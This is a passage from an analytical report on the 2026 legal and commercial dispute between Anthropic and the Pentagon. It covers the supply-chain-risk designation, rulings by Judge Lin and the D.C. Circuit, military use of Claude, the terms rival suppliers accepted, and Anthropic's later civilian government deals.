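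Lin pointed out in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that Hegseth's post, read literally, barred a company that used Claude to run its customer service chatbot from being a defence contractor. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that he had no legal authority for this bar, but he did not withdraw it. Agencies acted on Trump's order within days. The Treasury, the State Department and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used it.

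Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes. The older is 10 U.S.C. 3252. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got malware into the Pentagon's classified networks on a USB drive. The statute covers the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise undermine it, in order to spy on it or disrupt it. The secretary can exclude a supplier that poses this danger from these systems, but must first find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and explain this to Congress.

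The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition, in 41 U.S.C. 4713, is similar but covers what "any person" may do, not only an adversary. A company excluded under this act has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged the designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, and it challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's bar on contractors before Lin in California.

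In court, the government described the section 3252 designation as much narrower than Hegseth's post. Its lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and, under a general licence, to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems. The law firm Wiley lists these assurances in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Pentagon's instructions were broader. On 5 March its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off all Pentagon systems within 180 days and applied the prohibition to all contracts with the defence industry.

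Michael kept negotiating after the designation. On 2 March he had written the four-page memo that justified it, in which he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email about the latest contract draft.

### Lin's rulings

Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. In both rulings she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

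Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment prohibits. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

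Lin's finding about motive relied on the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk increased when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The Pentagon had not called the two limits a security risk in the two years they had been in force, and during that time it had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

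The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused its terms without comment. But its lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that the company would have been designated even if it had signed, which made it harder to attribute the designation to its refusal to sign.

She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond. Given the chance, Anthropic could have answered Michael's main fear, that it might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it has no access to deployed models. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. The government then dropped the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation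 and argued instead that it might "poison" a future version.

Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He did not discuss any less intrusive measure in his decision or his letters to Congress. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, did it instead. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result.

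Lin ruled partly against Anthropic, rejecting its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers and finding for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or no action.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it heard the case. The judges weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Nearly all the outside briefs supported Anthropic, including those from 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google.

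On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a risk covered by the act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They found that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the act or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

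The D.C. Circuit's ruling conflicts with Lin's partly because the statutes differ. A court can find that Anthropic is not an "adversary" under section 3252 and still find that it is covered by a law about "any person". But both statutes' definitions refer to sabotage and malicious changes, so Lin's argument that a supplier's open contract demands are neither would apply to both. The courts also used different evidence of what Congress meant. Lin cited a Senate report on the threat from malicious code, whereas the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises that reliance on a dictionary.

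The two courts' disagreement about the Constitution, which the statutes can't explain, arose partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin was also judging Trump's order and the bar on contractors, which went far beyond military systems, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. A court could consistently allow that exclusion and forbid the wider punishment. But Lin found that even the section 3252 designation, which was also confined to Pentagon procurement, was retaliation, so on that point the two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same dispute.

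The judges also read the facts differently. At the argument in May, Katsas was willing to set aside both the officials' rhetoric and the fear of a "kill switch", since the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Lin did not think opacity was enough to make a supplier a security risk, because the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. By that standard, the Pentagon would have to exclude Anthropic's competitors too. The Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart, and Lin traced it to the company's public criticism. The government's lawyers treated the same criticism as evidence of hostility and therefore a legitimate reason for distrust.

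Lin's reading fits the officials' behaviour better. People who expected Anthropic to sabotage their systems would hardly have tried to close a deal with it the next day. She also noted that the government later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and that the National Security Agency was among the agencies that began to deploy it. In support of Katsas's position, testing may not reveal everything a large model will do, and a defence secretary needs wide discretion over what goes into military systems, even if he is also angry with the supplier. That is a good reason to let the Pentagon drop Claude, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security threat, because ordinary procurement law already lets the Pentagon change suppliers.

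### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

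The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based his prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In August Lin refused to delay her final order by even a week, and Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that the government was expected to fight it. On 3 September Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026). He was right about the designation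 under the 2018 act, which Lin had not ruled on. Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit's decision let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling still protected Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies from Trump's ban.

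## What the partnerships have brought in influence, restraint and business

### Claude in the war with Iran

The military was using Claude in the war with Iran in the same weeks that the government moved to ban it. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic products used in operations there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

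Claude's role in those operations is less certain because the details come from unnamed sources. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported that U.S. Central Command used Claude for "target identification" among other things. Reuters reported that the Pentagon had used Claude to support its operations and kept using it after the blacklisting. One expert told Reuters this was "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued the tool.

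Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. The military was still within that period when it used Claude in the Iran war, but *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) treated this use as a failure of the ban.

The reported use doesn't clearly break Anthropic's terms either. The two limits rule out fully autonomous weapons, and a model that suggests targets to an officer who decides is not one. Anthropic bars its ordinary customers from using Claude for targeting. If the reports are right, the exceptions for government grew from foreign intelligence analysis in 2024 to helping choose bombing targets less than two years later.

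Nobody outside the military can tell whether officers checked Claude's suggestions properly. Amodei could not say whether Claude had played a part in the strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, so if the military breached Anthropic's limits, the company would probably learn of it from a journalist or a whistleblower. It could then complain, sue or refuse the next contract. It could also train a later model to refuse the forbidden use, though the Pentagon would test that model first and could decline to install it.

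Anthropic's refusal to sign in February 2026 is therefore the only act of restraint that outsiders can observe. How much it restrained the military depends on what the Pentagon's other suppliers agreed to.

### The terms rivals accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then, after Altman came under heavy criticism, hastily added the surveillance guardrails that Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement prohibits using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions". The first two are close to Anthropic's two limits, and the third goes beyond them.

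If the contract does say this, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic. In February a senior official had told Axios that both limits involved a large grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The phrase "mass domestic surveillance" is no clearer in an OpenAI contract. The Pentagon may have accepted it there because OpenAI's clauses only repeat what the law already forbids, because they leave the Pentagon to interpret them, or because it trusted OpenAI more. The contract's "System Oversight" section might help explain this, but the government redacted all of it.

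The same contract lets OpenAI place engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, to help staff use the system. These engineers may see things that Anthropic says it cannot see from outside. But their job is to make the model useful to the military, and they depend on the military for access.

Two other documents in the release show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to minimise how often its model refuses military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. Anthropic had already made a similar concession when it trained Claude Gov to refuse less.

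The released papers for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but one may be in a document that the government has not yet released. The Intercept has obtained a classified-network contract only for OpenAI and is still waiting for the equivalent papers from the others. The lack of an oversight section in the released papers therefore doesn't prove that Google and xAI asked for less.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Hegseth in a July letter that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the terms except that they permit "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether the Pentagon had offered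 any of the companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic (Warren, 2026).

Warren also explained why she thinks a standard of lawful use is too weak. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main restriction is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and she asked whether Hegseth planned to change it. She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyse the large commercial datasets it buys, which include Americans' personal data. A supplier that agrees to every lawful use therefore leaves both of Anthropic's concerns largely to the Pentagon's own rules.

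The Pentagon said it wanted several suppliers to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one company. Warren suspected another motive, citing a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. The Pentagon could have had both motives, but either way the deals weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the Pentagon loses little if Anthropic refuses its terms and eight other suppliers remain.

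### Influence over officials

By September the administration was sending contradictory messages about Anthropic. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Bloomberg that the company and the government were "in tune together", after appearing on stage with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown. The next day Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the messaging seems contradictory "because it is" (*Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned that other companies might avoid doing business with it for fear of becoming "the administration's next target".

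Even the Pentagon was inconsistent. The National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, was using Anthropic's Mythos model by April, while the department was telling courts that the company endangered national security. In June the New York Times reported that the agency had lost access to an Anthropic tool. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public-sector head, Teresa Carlson, nonetheless said in September that Mythos and another model, Opus, would become available "on the high side", which usually means in classified environments.

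Anthropic's theory of influence depends on officials taking its advice about how to use AI. The National Security Agency's use of Mythos shows that the agency wanted the model, but it doesn't show that anyone there took that advice.

The clearest test of Anthropic's standing came in mid-2026, when the government briefly put export controls on two of the company's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, because of national security concerns. *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Edwards, 2026) reported that access to both models returned on 1 July across Anthropic's platforms and cloud services, after the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic had long asked Washington to use export controls against China's access to chips, and two years of government work did not stop officials from applying the same kind of power to its own products. The company can fairly point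 out that the controls were short-lived, and they might have lasted longer if officials had distrusted it completely. Carlson said Anthropic had "worked very closely with the White House" on releasing its models.

Carlson also came closest to naming an effect on policy. She called the arrival of Mythos a "wake-up call" and credited the US technology industry with urging the White House to look at the model. She said this changed how people thought about standards, regulation and who should have access to such systems. She has an obvious interest in saying so, and she named no specific rule. If she is right, officials changed their minds because they saw what a new model could do, and Anthropic could have shown them that without selling to the military.

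### What Congress has taken up

Congress has begun work on one of the two limits. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence authorisation bill to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate committee's approval the following month. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The full Senate had yet to vote, and the two chambers had to agree on a text. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress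 that month to put "robust guardrails" into the bill.

A separate bipartisan Senate bill would direct the defence secretary to create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Reporting could give Congress some of the information that Anthropic lacks about how the military uses commercial models.

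Surveillance has received less attention than weapons. Warren's letter put detailed questions about it to Hegseth, but a senator's letter creates no legal limit.

It is hard to credit the partnerships with any of this. Kelly added his provision three months after a public fight over autonomous weapons, so the fight may well have helped. Nothing connects the provision to the briefings and exercises through which Anthropic had agreed to advise the Pentagon. The same is true of OpenAI's added guardrails, which followed public criticism. Anthropic seems to have had more effect by refusing the Pentagon's terms than by working under the earlier ones. A defender of the strategy could answer that the refusal mattered only because the military was already using Claude, and that nobody would have noticed if a company with no defence business had declined to start one. That is a fair point, but a supplier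 can use this kind of influence only once.

### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The Pentagon took about as long to remove Claude as its orders had allowed. In March its chief information officer set a 180-day deadline, which ran out at the start of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

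Michael also said that all the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved off Claude "months ago", but the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven in late September. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had switched most users to another model but kept Claude for some tasks. Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, because the government was defending the designation in court.

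He said the transition had "been great", and that troops on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Reuters had reported earlier in the year that officials across the government saw Anthropic's models as more capable than its rivals'. Both descriptions may have been accurate at the time, because models change quickly. One US official told Vincent that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about Claude itself.

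Michael's better argument was that the Pentagon had made a mistake in relying on a single model, whoever supplied it, because the lead in AI changes every month. This is a good reason to buy from several companies, but it was also a reason to keep Anthropic as one of them.

Anthropic's losses extend beyond the Pentagon agreement. Defence contractors began dropping Claude within days of the ban. Alexander Harstrick of J2 Ventures, an investment firm, said that ten of the companies it backs had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. He said that companies with large defence contracts interpret such requirements strictly. The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* reports that the GSA also removed Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule and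 from USAi.gov, its AI platform for agencies. Anthropic told the courts that the government's actions were doing it serious financial harm, but some of that harm would come from potential customers who never contact the company, and their number can't be known precisely.

### Civilian growth and the HHS award

Anthropic's civilian business recovered quickly after Lin suspended the ban. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and again in July. The Department of Energy's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" it.

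In late October, Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) said that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations used Claude. Weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February, and usage by federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. These are the company's own figures, and they start from a low base, because a year earlier the $1 offer was only two months old. The announcement doesn't define "usage", which could mean people, requests or the amount of text processed. Trump's order also did not cover the state and local bodies among the 500. Even so, growth this large makes it hard to believe that the dispute ruined Anthropic's reputation in government.

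Anthropic gave examples of how these customers use Claude. A federal security team used Mythos to find and patch a flaw in about two days. The flaw would have let an attacker take over a critical system, and human testers had missed it a month earlier. In a four-week pilot in Utah, 34 developers in ten state agencies tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and 71 per cent reported saving at least 20 hours. As the seller, Anthropic has reason to choose its best cases, and the Utah figure rests on the developers' own estimates.

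The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows how dependent an agency can become on Claude. It gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, then disabled access days after Trump's order. One employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, told NOTUS that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts" (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*). The FDA began moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Google's Gemini.

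On 19 October HHS announced that it planned to give Anthropic a new contract without competition. It called the contract a "limited continuity of services award", meant to last until it could hold a competition among several suppliers. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reported that HHS justified the award by saying only Claude could meet its needs for chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls.

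Several companies sell all of those things. The department's argument works only because it defined the requirement as continuing "the existing Claude deployment", which no other company can do. Tillipman said the notice looked like an admission that HHS depended on Claude. If switching was too painful or expensive, she said, the department had negotiated badly despite many warnings. She did not consider "this is going to be a pain" a normal justification for skipping competition.

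HHS has a reasonable practical case, because its staff had already lost Claude once that year, and moving them to another product for a few months, then perhaps to a third after the competition, would waste time and money. But the department had learned how suddenly it could lose a supplier, and seven months later it still had no replacement ready.

### From $1 to a 40 per cent discount

The HHS notice appeared twelve days before the $1 offer was due to end. The GSA had cancelled that offer in the spring, but it was running again by September, when Anthropic extended it by a month. *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) gives the price as $1 per user rather than per agency, but at either price Claude was almost free.

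On 27 October Anthropic and the GSA announced the replacement. Agencies now get 40 per cent off Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software. They pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, with no minimum commitment. State, local, tribal and territorial governments get the discount too. Agencies can order through the same GSA schedule that the GSA had removed Anthropic from earlier in the year.

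Anthropic's announcement put the estimated saving to the government at $1 billion. If that saving comes wholly from the 40 per cent discount, it implies a volume of sales:

- purchases at list price: $1 billion ÷ 0.40 = $2.5 billion
- amount the government would pay: $2.5 billion − $1 billion = $1.5 billion

The $1.5 billion would be more than seven times the Pentagon agreement's $200 million ceiling, but it is inferred from a forecast, and no agency has promised to spend it. The announcement gives no period for the saving, so the money could arrive over one year or several. The estimate also assumes that agencies would otherwise have bought the same amount at full price. The new agreement is a very large increase over what agencies had been paying.

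In August 2025 Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, protested to the Government Accountability Office that the GSA's $1 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI broke rules on pricing and competition and would lead to lock-in (Washington Technology, *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2025). Chaillan runs Ask Sage, a company that helps organisations use AI products, so he had a commercial interest in stopping the deals. The HHS notice suggests that he was right about lock-in for at least one large customer. The low price also let agencies find out whether Claude was worth having, and they can still leave because they made no minimum commitment.

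OpenAI had also moved its federal customers to usage-based pricing a month earlier, while Google was still offering Gemini for 47 cents per agency until mid-November. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) described agencies across the government as dealing with "dependency on promotional pricing". It added that usage-based pricing brings a different problem, because the research firm Gartner finds token-based bills hard to predict. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost. An agency that gave Claude to all its staff when it was nearly free now has to budget for all their usage or limit who can use it.
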